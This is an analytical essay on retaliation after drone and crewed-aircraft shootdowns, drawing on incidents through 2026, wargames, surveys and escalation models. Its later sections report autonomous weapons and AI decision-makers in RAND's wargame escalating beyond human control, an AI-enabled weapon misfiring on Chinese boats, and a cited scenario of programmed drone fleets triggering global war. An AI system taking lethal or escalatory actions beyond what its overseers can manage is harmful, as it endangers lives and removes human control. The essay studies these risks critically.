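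The loss of a crewed aircraft that weekend showed the value of waiting before retaliating. On December 4, a US F-16 went down near the strait. *US probes possible friendly fire in F-16 downing over Hormuz* (Hürriyet Daily News) reported that US intelligence agencies had detected no flashes on the ground that would indicate Iranian fire, and that intercepted messages showed Iranian officials asking who had brought the jet down. Two days after the crash, CENTCOM said a preliminary assessment pointed to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). In June, the United States had bombed Iran the day after losing the Apache. An equally quick strike in December would have punished Iran for an American mistake.

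### Crews, targets and deterrence

States mostly held back when their drones were shot down. In the cases described here, from 2011 to 2026, only the United States openly responded with air strikes, after losing an MQ-1 in May 2026, and it also had other reasons for those strikes. Turkey did not retaliate when the United States shot down a Turkish drone over Syria in October 2023. By contrast, Russia in 2015, Israel in 2018 and the United States in June 2026 all used force after losing a crewed aircraft.

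This evidence is limited, because the list includes only three crewed losses, two of them during exchanges of fire, and incidents are more likely to become famous when somebody retaliates. CSIS points out that American and Soviet aircraft fired on each other many times during the Cold War, sometimes with deaths, and that the response was local or there was none. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American EC-121 surveillance plane and killed all 31 people aboard. President Nixon considered air strikes, but settled for resuming the flights with fighter escorts and sending warships. Shooting down a crewed aircraft therefore doesn't make retaliation inevitable, even when the crew dies. It probably makes retaliation more likely, and certainly makes it harder to pretend that nothing happened.

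The drones' locations also mattered. The RQ-170 was deep inside Iran and the drone Turkey shot down was over Turkey, so their owners would have had trouble justifying force even if they had wanted to use it. By the American account, the Global Hawk and the MQ-1 were over international waters, and those are the two drone losses after which an American president approved strikes or US forces carried them out. The MQ-9 over the Black Sea doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because Russia has nuclear weapons and had denied touching the drone.

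These cases offer little evidence that retaliation protects later drones. After the strikes of May 2026, Iran continued to shoot down American drones, or at least claimed to. Restraint didn't protect them either. Russian jets were harassing American drones again within months of the Black Sea collision. Supporters of retaliation could argue that Iran would otherwise have shot down even more drones, and these cases don't rule that out. In 2018 and again in June 2026, retaliation drew a response from the country that had been bombed.

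None of the drones described here is known to have fired at its attacker. The RQ-170 and the Global Hawk were unarmed, and the drone over Turkey was a small surveillance craft. Israel said that the Iranian drone carried explosives, but those were for use against a target on the ground. MQ-9s and MQ-1s can carry missiles, but neither the American nor the Iranian accounts mention one firing back, and CENTCOM said that fighter aircraft carried out the response in May. Little is public about most of the MQ-9s that Iran claims to have shot down, so it is not certain that none of them fired. The clearest American case of a drone firing at its attacker is still the armed Predator that fired at an Iraqi jet in 2002.

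These incidents are therefore only indirect evidence about self-defense by unmanned platforms. When Trump called off the strikes in 2019, no Iranian or American had died, so both governments could stop without leaving a death unanswered. If the Global Hawk had been armed and killed the missile crew that fired at it, Iran would have had soldiers' deaths to respond to before Trump had heard about the incident.

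The table covers the main losses. The aircraft that had people aboard are marked as crewed.

| Aircraft lost | Where it was | Who brought it down, and the reason given | Response | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US RQ-170, 2011 | Inside Iran | Iran, defending its airspace; US officials blamed a malfunction | US asked for it back | Iran refused and built copies |
| Drone thought to be Russian, October 2015 | Inside Turkey | Turkey, after warnings | None visible | Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November |
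| Russian Su-24 (crewed), November 2015 | Turkey or Syria, disputed | Turkey, after warnings | Strikes on Turkish-backed rebels; sanctions | Turkey expressed regret in 2016 |
| Iranian drone, February 2018 | Inside Israel, which Iran denied | Israel, to stop what it called an attack | Israel struck the drone's base | Syria shot down an Israeli jet |
| Israeli F-16 (crewed), February 2018 | Returning from a strike in Syria | Syria, during the Israeli strike | Israeli attack on 12 targets | Further Israeli-Iranian clashes that spring |
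| US Global Hawk, June 2019 | International or Iranian airspace, disputed | Iran, citing an intrusion | Air strikes canceled; cyber operation; sanctions | US said it brought down an Iranian drone in July |
| US MQ-9, March 2023 | Over the Black Sea; Russia said in a closed area | Russian jet, by collision; Russia denied contact | Protest; video released; flights moved | Russia harassed US drones over Syria |
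| US MQ-1, May 2026 | International or Iranian waters, disputed | Iran, citing an intrusion | Strikes on radar and drone command sites | Iranian warning, then attacks on US bases after the June 5 strikes |
| US Apache (crewed), June 2026 | Near the Strait of Hormuz | Iran, according to the US | Strikes ordered by the president | Iranian attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan |
| At least two US MQ-1s, September 2026 | Over the Strait of Hormuz, according to Iran | Iran, in renewed fighting | None announced | Iran claimed more drones |

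## What wargames and surveys show about losing a drone

Turkey shot down both a drone and a jet in 2015, but the two incidents, like any two real shootdowns, differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. Researchers can remove such differences by giving several groups of people the same invented crisis and changing only whether the lost aircraft had a crew. Lin-Greenberg used this method to test his hypothesis of remote-controlled restraint.

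### Calculation and anger

Lin-Greenberg expects restraint partly because leaders weigh what retaliation would achieve against what it would risk. A government that retaliates for practical reasons wants to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapons that would carry it out or by showing that attacks will be punished. After a small loss there is less harm to prevent, and a large response could provoke a larger one. Leaders also consider whether letting an attack pass will make them look weak to voters or rivals, but Lin-Greenberg predicts they will worry less about this after losing a drone.

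He also expects restraint because the loss of a machine should cause much less anger than a pilot's death. Angry people want to punish whoever hurt them, and experiments suggest that they accept more risk to do so.

If leaders mainly calculate, we would expect them to respond more strongly to losing a $130 million Global Hawk than to losing a cheap surveillance drone. The price should hardly matter if they act mainly out of anger.

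### Seven teams and one missile

Lin-Greenberg held the wargames described in *Game of Drones* (2019) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in the fall of 2017. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five. Half had worked in air defense or drone operations. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations center and had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed each team afterward.

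All seven teams received the same story except for the type of aircraft and the fate of its crew. Dakastan, a fictional US ally, has a border dispute with its neighbor Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small crewed plane, and that its crew of four had died. The aircraft was in friendly airspace in both versions, so no team could excuse Katunia by saying the Americans were trespassing.

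None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended strikes. One moved future flights farther from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another proposed condemning the attack at the United Nations, escorting later drone flights with fighters, and imposing sanctions if Katunia kept its missiles near the border. It also threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. A third suggested a diplomatic protest, a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight. The fourth chose a show of force near the border. *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg's (2019) doctoral dissertation, reports that this team had first agreed to destroy the missile site.

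All three teams that lost the crewed plane recommended strikes, though they tried to limit the damage. One chose aircraft hangars, where it expected few casualties. Another chose a single missile site and planned to hit it from Dakastan's airspace. The third planned to strike only Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the crew's bodies. Two teams would have sent troops into Katunia to bring the bodies back.

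The result is a little less clear-cut than "three out of three" because that plan was conditional. If the crew's bodies had fallen in Dakastan, the team might have had no reason to strike anything.

Seven games are too few for proper statistics, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but it is possible to estimate roughly how often chance alone would produce this result. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would give the crewed plane to exactly those three about 3% of the time, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. If the team with the conditional plan doesn't count as recommending strikes, the chance rises to 1 in 7, or about 14%.

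### What the teams said

The teams that lost a drone joked about it. "Where do you bury the survivors?" one Army officer asked. Another participant suggested sending Katunia a bill for the Predator, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." On the teams that lost a crew, an Army colonel said that "the gloves are off", and an Air Force officer called recovering the bodies "an automatic choice".

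The teams that lost a drone still took the shootdown seriously. Three of the four worried about looking weak, which Lin-Greenberg had not expected. A Navy petty officer said doing nothing "gives them a win", and others feared Katunia would go on to attack aircraft with people aboard. These teams wanted to deter Katunia and thought they could do it without killing anyone.

They also worried that a strike would lead to a wider fight. So did two of the three teams that had lost a crew, but those teams were more willing to take the risk. On one of these teams, a cyber officer argued for moving forces into position and waiting to see whether Katunia changed its behavior, but his teammates overruled him.

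The discussions support calculation more than anger as an explanation for the teams' choices. Participants talked mostly about deterrence, reputation and escalation, and even those who had lost a crew did not use words such as "vengeance". Lin-Greenberg thinks their training in the law of armed conflict may have discouraged such language. Still, two of the three teams that lost a crew showed a desire to punish Katunia, while none of the teams that lost a drone did.

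The games can't separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of four deaths. The aircraft also differed in price, at about $17 million for an MC-12 and just over $4 million for a Predator. That difference probably mattered little, because the teams that lost the MC-12 never mentioned its price.

### When the pilot survives

To separate the crew from the deaths, Lin-Greenberg gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers in a survey. Some read that a rival had shot down a drone. Others read that it had shot down a crewed aircraft, and that the pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. Each officer then picked one of five responses, which Lin-Greenberg scored from 1 to 5:

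1. no action
2. a formal diplomatic protest
3. economic sanctions
4. a show of military force
5. a limited airstrike on the missile site that fired

On average, the officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone, even when they compared with officers whose pilot had survived.

The dissertation gives a fuller breakdown for a smaller sample of 78 officers and for 1,609 members of the American public. In that version, the rival shot down either a Global Hawk or a crewed U-2 in international airspace. The officers' average score was 3.1 when the drone was shot down, 3.7 when the U-2 pilot was captured, 3.9 when the pilot was rescued and 4.2 when the pilot died. The table shows how many people chose a military response, meaning a show of force or an airstrike. The public figures combine answers about militarily weak and strong rivals.

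| What the rival shot down | Officers choosing a military response | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public choosing a military response | Public choosing an airstrike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Crewed aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |

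The officer figures cover only about 20 people per row, so the gap between 21% and 32% is just two officers. The public figures are much more reliable and show the same pattern. Americans were about twice as likely to want an airstrike after a pilot was rescued as after a drone was lost, although nobody had died in either case.

Lin-Greenberg suggests that shooting at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that the pilot's survival is only luck. That would help explain why the United States struck Iran after losing an Apache in June 2026, even though the crew had survived. Alternatively, people may have assumed the crewed aircraft was worth more.

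In the survey, about one officer in five would have bombed a missile site over the loss of a drone, although no wargame team recommended it. The survey listed an airstrike as an option and had officers decide alone, while members of a wargame team had to persuade each other. A staff discussion may therefore prevent some strikes that an individual officer would favor, which matters when a government considers letting a single commander return fire to defend a drone.

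Another weakness is that the five-point scale treats the step from a protest to sanctions as equal to the step from a show of force to an airstrike, but only an airstrike is likely to kill someone. The percentages are therefore more informative than the averages. In a later article, *Evaluating Escalation* (2023), Lin-Greenberg proposes ranking escalation partly by the means a state uses, because older measures often leave out drones and cyber operations.

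### Equal treatment in theory

One Air Force lieutenant colonel in the survey wrote that whether the aircraft had a crew "should be immaterial to the policy response". Most of the operators and policymakers whom CSIS consulted also started from the position that crewed and uncrewed aircraft should be treated the same, but their answers then diverged. They discussed four scenarios: hunting militants over a country like Afghanistan with its permission, helping French troops under attack in Africa, patrolling near China over the East China Sea, and flying into Pakistan after it had threatened to shoot down American aircraft.

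The participants generally saw a drone as a less provocative signal than a crewed aircraft. They also largely agreed that a naval commander in international waters would be more likely to fire at an approaching drone than at a crewed aircraft that looked equally threatening. CSIS describes drones as a possible "new rung" on the escalation ladder, stronger than doing nothing but less serious than risking a crew.

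The contrast with Lin-Greenberg's results may partly reflect how the researchers posed the question. The CSIS participants compared the two kinds of aircraft directly, so those who knew that US policy classes both as military aircraft had a reason to give the same answer for both. Each of Lin-Greenberg's respondents saw only one kind, so they had no second answer to keep consistent with the first. His method is a better guide to what people would do in a crisis, when only one aircraft has gone down. CSIS's discussions can't show how large the difference is, but they suggest that a government's policy of treating the two equally is a poor predictor of how its commanders will act.

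### Drones draw more fire

If a state expects no serious response to shooting down a drone, it has less reason to hold its fire. Lin-Greenberg tested this in a second survey with the roles reversed. In the scenario, an armed foreign aircraft approached a coalition base in the Middle East and ignored radio calls. It had approached five times in the past week, but never so closely. Half of the 78 officers read that it was a crewed Su-25 attack jet, and half that it was an Iranian Shahed 129 drone. In the jet group, 10% would have shot the aircraft down, compared with 51% in the drone group. In a sample of 303 members of the American public, the figures were 9% and 36%.

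Lin-Greenberg also gave his wargame participants a similar problem, in which a Katunian aircraft had crossed into Dakastan and would reach an air base with American forces in 30 minutes. Three teams faced an Su-25 jet and four faced a CH-4 armed drone. The teams that faced the jet wondered whether the pilot was lost, had a broken radio or wanted to defect. The teams that faced the drone were quicker to assume an attack, although a drone can also get lost or lose its control link.

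All three teams facing the jet sent fighters to meet it and gave the pilot several chances to turn back. One would have kept escorting it indefinitely unless it directly threatened people on the ground. The teams facing the drone also set conditions before shooting but skipped some steps. One of these teams called its plan a "turkey shoot". In interviews afterward, participants who had faced the jet said they would have shot down a drone sooner, and one described doing so as a "non-escalation".

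The teams were more patient with the jet than with the drone, but not only because a pilot's life was at stake. A fighter pilot on one team pointed out that warning shots are useless against an aircraft with nobody aboard to see them. Teams might be more patient with a drone that could receive and answer a warning.

If defenders shoot down drones more often than crewed aircraft, that could cancel out the benefit of milder responses to losing a drone. A rough calculation from the officers' answers assumes that each side would behave as they said. Out of 100 drone intrusions, the defenders would shoot down about 51, and the owners would answer 21% of those losses with an airstrike, making about 11 airstrikes. Out of 100 intrusions by crewed aircraft, the defenders would shoot down about 10, and if the pilots died, the owners would answer 57% of those losses with an airstrike, making about 6.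 Drones would therefore lead to more airstrikes overall, despite leading to fewer per shootdown. The public's answers give about 3 airstrikes per 100 intrusions for drones and 2.5 for crewed aircraft.

The calculation shows why a milder response to each loss doesn't guarantee fewer strikes. Governments would probably also send drones more often than crewed aircraft, which would widen the gap. But the calculation isn't a forecast, because the two surveys described different crises, several of the percentages are based on four or five officers, and real rivals may not think like Americans. Using the wargame results would also give a different answer, because no team that lost a drone recommended a strike.

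Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks could also wear down restraint, and that a country with few drones would probably reach its limit sooner. His games ended after one loss. One of the drone teams had already threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, so a second round might have gone differently.

### Starting a confrontation

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran a larger wargame in October 2015. In CNAS's *Game of Drones*, four teams played two major powers, a minor power and an armed group through 12 scenarios over two days. Unlike Lin-Greenberg's teams, they played against each other, so they had to deal with an opponent's next move. In each round, the teams had 20 minutes to decide and the organizers had 10 minutes to work out the result.

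The teams playing states readily shot down drones that entered their territory or posed an obvious threat, with little risk of backlash. They also tried to escort some drones away, but this was less successful because they didn't know how to contact the operators. These results support the idea that drones attract fire but that their loss seldom causes a serious crisis.

The teams also took risks with drones that they might not have taken with pilots. They flew them over rivals' territory to gather intelligence and find targets. One major power joined a conflict that its public had little interest in, because it could help friendly forces cheaply and deny involvement. CNAS concluded that drones reduced the danger of each operation but raised the political and strategic danger, because they made states more likely to get into conflicts. It also warned that a state might try to get its own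 drone shot down to make the other side look like the aggressor.

Teams did not always prefer drones. Some players thought that sending a drone showed a lack of resolve. One team in a maritime dispute preferred a crewed patrol plane because a rival that acted against the plane would look more clearly like the aggressor. A government can thus discourage an attack by putting a crew at risk, and it loses that deterrent when it sends a drone instead.

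CNAS ran no matching games without drones, so its results can't show how often the teams would have taken the same risks with crewed aircraft. Its survey the following year provides a better comparison. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports in *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts* that almost 70% of those surveyed would send drones into contested territory, but only 38% would send crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg cites earlier studies in which US presidents, national security officials and the American public were also more willing to use drones.

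Flying a drone into disputed airspace is still far short of starting a war. Some researchers think surveillance drones can even prevent conflicts, because a government that sees a rival preparing to attack can move its own forces in time. Lin-Greenberg has made this argument in his case for drones. He says in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that leaders now use force in more kinds of situations, but that "these confrontations are not necessarily escalating".

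*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) extends the question to autonomous weapons. RAND published it in July 2026, but the author submitted it as a doctoral dissertation in August 2023, so it doesn't draw on the fighting with Iran. The author built a game-theoretic model of a confrontation between major powers over a third country, in which each rival chooses its best response to the other. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of winning, making the war cheaper, or increasing the political benefits of fighting.

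None of these effects is certain, and the author thinks the United States could and should counter them by investing in technology that makes American forces more likely to win and cheaper to mobilize. Such technology would make an American promise to defend the third country more believable, and the author considers it a better deterrent than technology that only makes fighting cheaper. The conclusions depend on the model's assumptions, but they help explain how a weapon could reduce the danger in one incident and still make war more tempting.

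### Indians, Russians and other Americans

Nearly all the evidence for restraint after losing a drone comes from Americans. The main exception is the CNAS survey, which CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes in full. In 2016 CNAS questioned 656 people who generally knew more than the public about military affairs, 259 members of the American public, and 263 members of the Indian public. Respondents imagined that a rival had shot down one of their country's aircraft over disputed territory, then said whether they would approve of shooting down the rival's next military plane there, crewed or uncrewed.

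Among the American public, 64% approved of escalation after the loss of a crewed aircraft, but only 23% did after the loss of a drone. The experts answered similarly. Indians were also somewhat more willing to escalate over a crewed aircraft than over a drone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. They were substantially more willing than Americans to escalate over a drone.

CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to cross-border violence because of the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir. If so, restraint may be weakest along tense borders, where armies have many opportunities to shoot down each other's drones. The Indian sample was small and came from a website where people do paid tasks, so it didn't represent India as a whole. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings about American officers also apply to Indian or Iranian ones.

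The 102 experts from outside the United States answered much as the American experts did. But experts who choose to answer a Washington think tank's survey may have more in common with each other than with the officials who run an air defense command.

In the RAND dissertation's scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This casts some doubt on the idea that removing soldiers from danger makes every public more willing to fight. The author asked about starting an intervention, not about how Russians would react to losing a drone.

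People with military experience may also be less restrained than civilians. CNAS found that respondents who had served were more likely than others to approve of escalation after the loss of a drone, but not after the loss of a crewed aircraft. Those who had served may care more about the attack than about whether anyone died. The officers Lin-Greenberg studied were more willing than the public to use force after both drone and crewed losses. This matters for self-defense because, in the first minutes, a military commander will usually decide whether to fire.

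No one appears to have repeated Lin-Greenberg's shootdown games with officers from other countries from 2024 to 2026. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, a report on one of his talks, describes the participants in his wargames as senior military officers. But the games he published in 2022 also included enlisted personnel and a civilian Defense Department employee, and most teams had more junior members than senior ones. None of the participants had to answer to voters, unlike President Trump, who approved strikes over a drone in 2019 before calling them off.

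Lin-Greenberg's experiments are good evidence that American officers would respond less forcefully to the first loss of an unarmed drone than to the loss of a crew. His book *The Remote Revolution* (2025) also draws on historical cases, but the experiments alone don't support its publisher's claim that his findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilizing than commonly argued.

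### When the drone kills its attacker

In Lin-Greenberg's shootdown games and surveys, as in the Global Hawk incident, the drone was shot down without firing. If the Predator over Dakastan had been armed, and its operator had killed the Katunian missile crew as their missile approached, the absence of an American crew on board would not have calmed the Katunians.

The teams that had lost a crew are probably the closest guide to how Katunia would react, and all three planned for strikes. The comparison is imperfect. Katunia would have fired first, so its leaders might accept the deaths as a consequence of their own attack or try to hide them. They might also be angrier than the Americans in the game, because an operator who was in no danger would have killed the soldiers on Katunian soil.

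The teams that lost a drone had already considered the risks of retaliating. A fighter pilot argued against bombing the missile site because of the "high risk of casualties", and a teammate said that Katunia would "definitely respond to any targeted strike". Return fire could kill the same people at the same site. It might also save the drone, and Katunia could plausibly find deaths during its own attack easier to accept than deaths in a strike the next day, but none of these studies tested either possibility.

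A direct test would put the players in charge of Katunia. Every team would learn that its missile crew had fired on an American aircraft and died when the aircraft fired back, but only half the teams would learn that the aircraft was a drone, while the rest would learn that it had a pilot. If the teams facing the drone wanted harsher retaliation than the others, arming drones to defend themselves would carry a risk that the existing games can't measure. Lin-Greenberg needed only 28 people and half an hour for his shootdown scenario, so a navy that wants to put guns on its unmanned boats could easily run this test before it does.

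## What can go wrong when machines answer machines

A navy that arms its unmanned boats has to plan for opponents that do the same. A defensive shot could then lead in three ways to a fight that neither government wants. The boat could fire at something harmless. It could fire at a real attacker, as its orders allow, and the attacker's government could mistake the shot for the start of an offensive. Or the shot could trigger an automatic weapon on the other side, whose fire could trigger another. Mistaken identity is well documented in air defense, but the evidence on misread shots and chain reactions comes mostly from wargames and calculations.

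### Mistaken identity

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but sailors reported that it was descending and sending a military one. Navy investigators concluded that a sailor had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft at the airport, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to fit the data to what they already believed. The ship radioed warnings, but mostly on a military frequency that the airliner couldn't receive. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed everyone aboard.

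In the first weeks of the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. The Patriot's software had classified both jets as missiles. It misidentified the Tornado, whose identification transponder was probably not working, as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, so the crew fired in self-defense. As Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green explain in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), people had the final decision both times, but Army investigators found that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question", which researchers call automation bias.

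Telling operators to trust their equipment more would have helped in 1988, when the Vincennes crew disregarded correct data, but it would have made things worse in 2003, when the Patriot crews accepted wrong data.

In a more recent mistake, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a US MQ-9 drone in late February 2024, and both missed. The frigate had just arrived in the Red Sea to protect shipping from drone and missile attacks by the Houthis, a Yemeni militia. The MQ-9 had been flying with its transponder off, and the Germans had asked nearby allies about it before firing, according to a report cited by Sprenger (2024) in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*.

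If the MQ-9 had carried an automatic weapon programmed to ignore intent and react only to acts, the two missiles in flight would have been a clear act. The software could have identified the attack correctly, traced it to the right ship, and fired on an ally with more than 200 people aboard. Limiting the weapon to acts would not have prevented this, because the mistake was the attacker's.

People still make these errors in crewed aircraft and on the ground, so software that sometimes shoots at the wrong target could still do better than frightened people. In early March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Air Data News reported that a Kuwaiti fighter jet may have fired the missiles, which would mean that a pilot chose the targets. *Air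 Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* (Phillips, 2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down the F-16 lost in December, although the Pentagon has avoided the term "friendly fire". In September 2025, during a wave of alarm about drones, Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at a supposed drone that may have been a passenger plane. The Danish military's account differs from the evidence described in sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026).

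### How rare errors add up

A low error rate may not be low enough for a large fleet. Suppose the software on an unmanned boat wrongly fires in only 0.1% of its encounters. That is far better than the classifier in the earlier base-rate example, which wrongly flagged 2% of harmless approaches. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 2,000 encounters is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

or about 86%. Fifty boats that each meet one vessel a day would reach 2,000 encounters in 40 days, and would make two such errors on average.

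To bring the chance of any error in 2,000 encounters down to 1%, the navy would need software that makes about one error in 200,000 encounters. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, testers would have to run about 600,000 encounters without an error. No navy has that many real encounters, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulations, which include only the situations that somebody thought of.

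Software errors also tend to be correlated, because every boat runs the same program. In 2007, eight American F-22 fighters lost navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to a software fault. A fault like that on a fleet of armed boats might cause no trouble for months and then make many of them fire on the same day. The average number of errors could stay the same, but a government can apologize for one mistaken shot much more easily than for a dozen.

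The people who write rules of engagement may also pay too little attention to a weapon's accuracy. In a wargame in Lamparth, Corso and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* (2024), 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a standoff near Taiwan between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, which later misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Some teams were told that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, but *Human vs. Machine* reports no effect on their choices. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a small effect, but one would hope for a large one.

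### A correct shot that looks like an attack

Suppose a foreign patrol boat opens fire on an unmanned vessel, and the vessel's gun fires back, stops the attack and kills two sailors. The software has identified the attacker correctly and used no more force than its orders allow. The sailors' government still has to work out whether a minister ordered the shot, an operator approved it, or the gun fired by itself, either as designed or because of a fault. The captain of a crewed ship could explain over the radio within a minute, but the unmanned vessel's owner might need hours to go through the records, and the sailors' government might not believe the answer.

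CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* warns that the open use of unmanned systems may be more likely to provoke a response, even though losing one creates less pressure to retaliate.

RAND also expects machines to be worse than humans at understanding the signals people send in a crisis, especially signals that they want to de-escalate. A captain who has fired warning shots and wants to stop might turn away, point the gun at the sky and switch off the fire-control radar. A program that mainly tracks course and speed could mistake the turn for the start of another attack run. A human operator with a good camera would probably notice that the gun was pointing at the sky.

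### When each shot triggers another

No two countries' autonomous weapons are publicly known to have triggered each other. The closest case may be from Iraq in 2003, shortly after the Tornado was lost. A Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, the jet's equipment warned of a threat, and the pilot hit the radar with an anti-radiation missile. Nobody was hurt. The radar operators and the pilot were on the same side, and each was responding to an apparent threat.

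The following model is only an illustration of how such an exchange could grow. An engagement means that one platform fires on another, and each engagement triggers r further ones on average. The first triggers r, those trigger r², and so on. If r is below 1, the expected total, including the first engagement, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, and nothing in the model ensures a quick end. Real fleets would eventually run out of ammunition or targets, but that could take a while.

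The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the number of responses varies randomly around an average of r, following a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent events.

| r | Expected total engagements | Chance that nobody answers the first shot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% |
| 1 | No limit | 37% |

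Raising r from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total but hardly changes the chance that the first shot goes unanswered. A navy could therefore see several incidents end after one shot and wrongly conclude that its rules were safe. Chain lengths also vary widely around the average, with most chains short and a few very long.

Crowding raises r, since a shot can only trigger weapons within range or on the same network. A rule that lets each platform defend its neighbors also raises r, because five boats can then fire in response to one attack. Broad triggers have a similar effect. If both sides' weapons treat a fire-control radar as grounds to shoot, a boat that switches on its radar to defend itself becomes a target for the other side. Speed matters mainly because it leaves people no time to intervene.

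Distance, small magazines and a person who must approve each shot lower r. So does limiting automatic fire to incoming missiles, because destroying a missile gives the other side's weapons little to react to. The interceptor could still trigger those weapons if their software mistook it for an attack.

A navy controls only its own responses, but restraining them can be enough to limit an exchange of fire. Suppose Country B fires first. Each of B's shots triggers *a* shots by Country A on average, and each of A's triggers *b* shots by B. The expected total number of shots is then (1 + *a*)/(1 − *ab*), as long as *ab* is below 1. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 1.5, the total is 16. If A halves *a* to 0.3, the total falls to about 2.4, even with *b* unchanged. However, A has to guess *b*, since B is unlikely to publish it.

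In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine leaders on both sides programming "red lines" into fleets of border drones and tightening them to look tough during negotiations. One violation triggers a counterattack that crosses a deeper line, and leaders who want to stop the drones look weak. The political part is believable, since governments do adjust their forces to make a point. But the scenario also assumes that armed forces have handed nearly all control to software, and it ends in a global war that kills almost everyone. It describes a possible chain of events, without evidence of how likely it is.

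### The stock-market comparison

People who worry about such chains often compare them to a "flash crash". On May 6, 2010, the main US stock indexes plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. At one point the Dow Jones was down about 9% on the day. Regulators found that one automated program had sold $4.1 billion of stock-index futures without regard to price. High-speed trading programs then bought and resold many of the same contracts among themselves, and other buyers withdrew.

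The comparison holds in that a group of programs can behave badly even if each follows its instructions. The firms had tested their own programs but could not test them against everyone else's. Two navies would have the same problem, because each has a strong reason to keep its software secret. Horowitz and colleagues use "tight coupling" to describe a system in which one action directly causes another, with little time or opportunity for people to intervene, and warn that automation can increase it.

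The comparison with a market crash is misleading about speed, though. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, while a missile takes seconds or minutes to arrive and a boat may carry only a few. A chain of engagements at sea would usually leave more time to intervene than a market crash does, unless the platforms were very close together or the weapons were jammers or cyberattacks.

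The markets also had exchanges that could step in. During the 2010 flash crash, the futures exchange automatically stopped trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and stock exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. A chain of military responses would probably be slower than a flash crash but harder to stop, because no authority above two navies can pause both fleets, and the sinking of a ship can't be reversed.

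### Two wargames with different answers

RAND's wargame, published in 2020, is the most cited evidence for escalation at machine speed. The game is set in a future where China is the leading power in East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance it, and all of them have AI and autonomous weapons. RAND reported that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, who led the research, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways the humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

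An account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves in the wargame. Japan and the United States held an exercise around disputed islands and set their ships' missile defenses to fully autonomous, but China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down allied unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets, and the fleets took casualties and withdrew.

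RAND's researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Wong says that the first deaths made it "a different game". The allies had lost only machines when they decided to sink the submarine, which fits poorly with the idea that countries show restraint when they lose only remote-controlled machines. But the allies were responding to a whole submarine campaign, which is a much bigger provocation than the loss of one drone.

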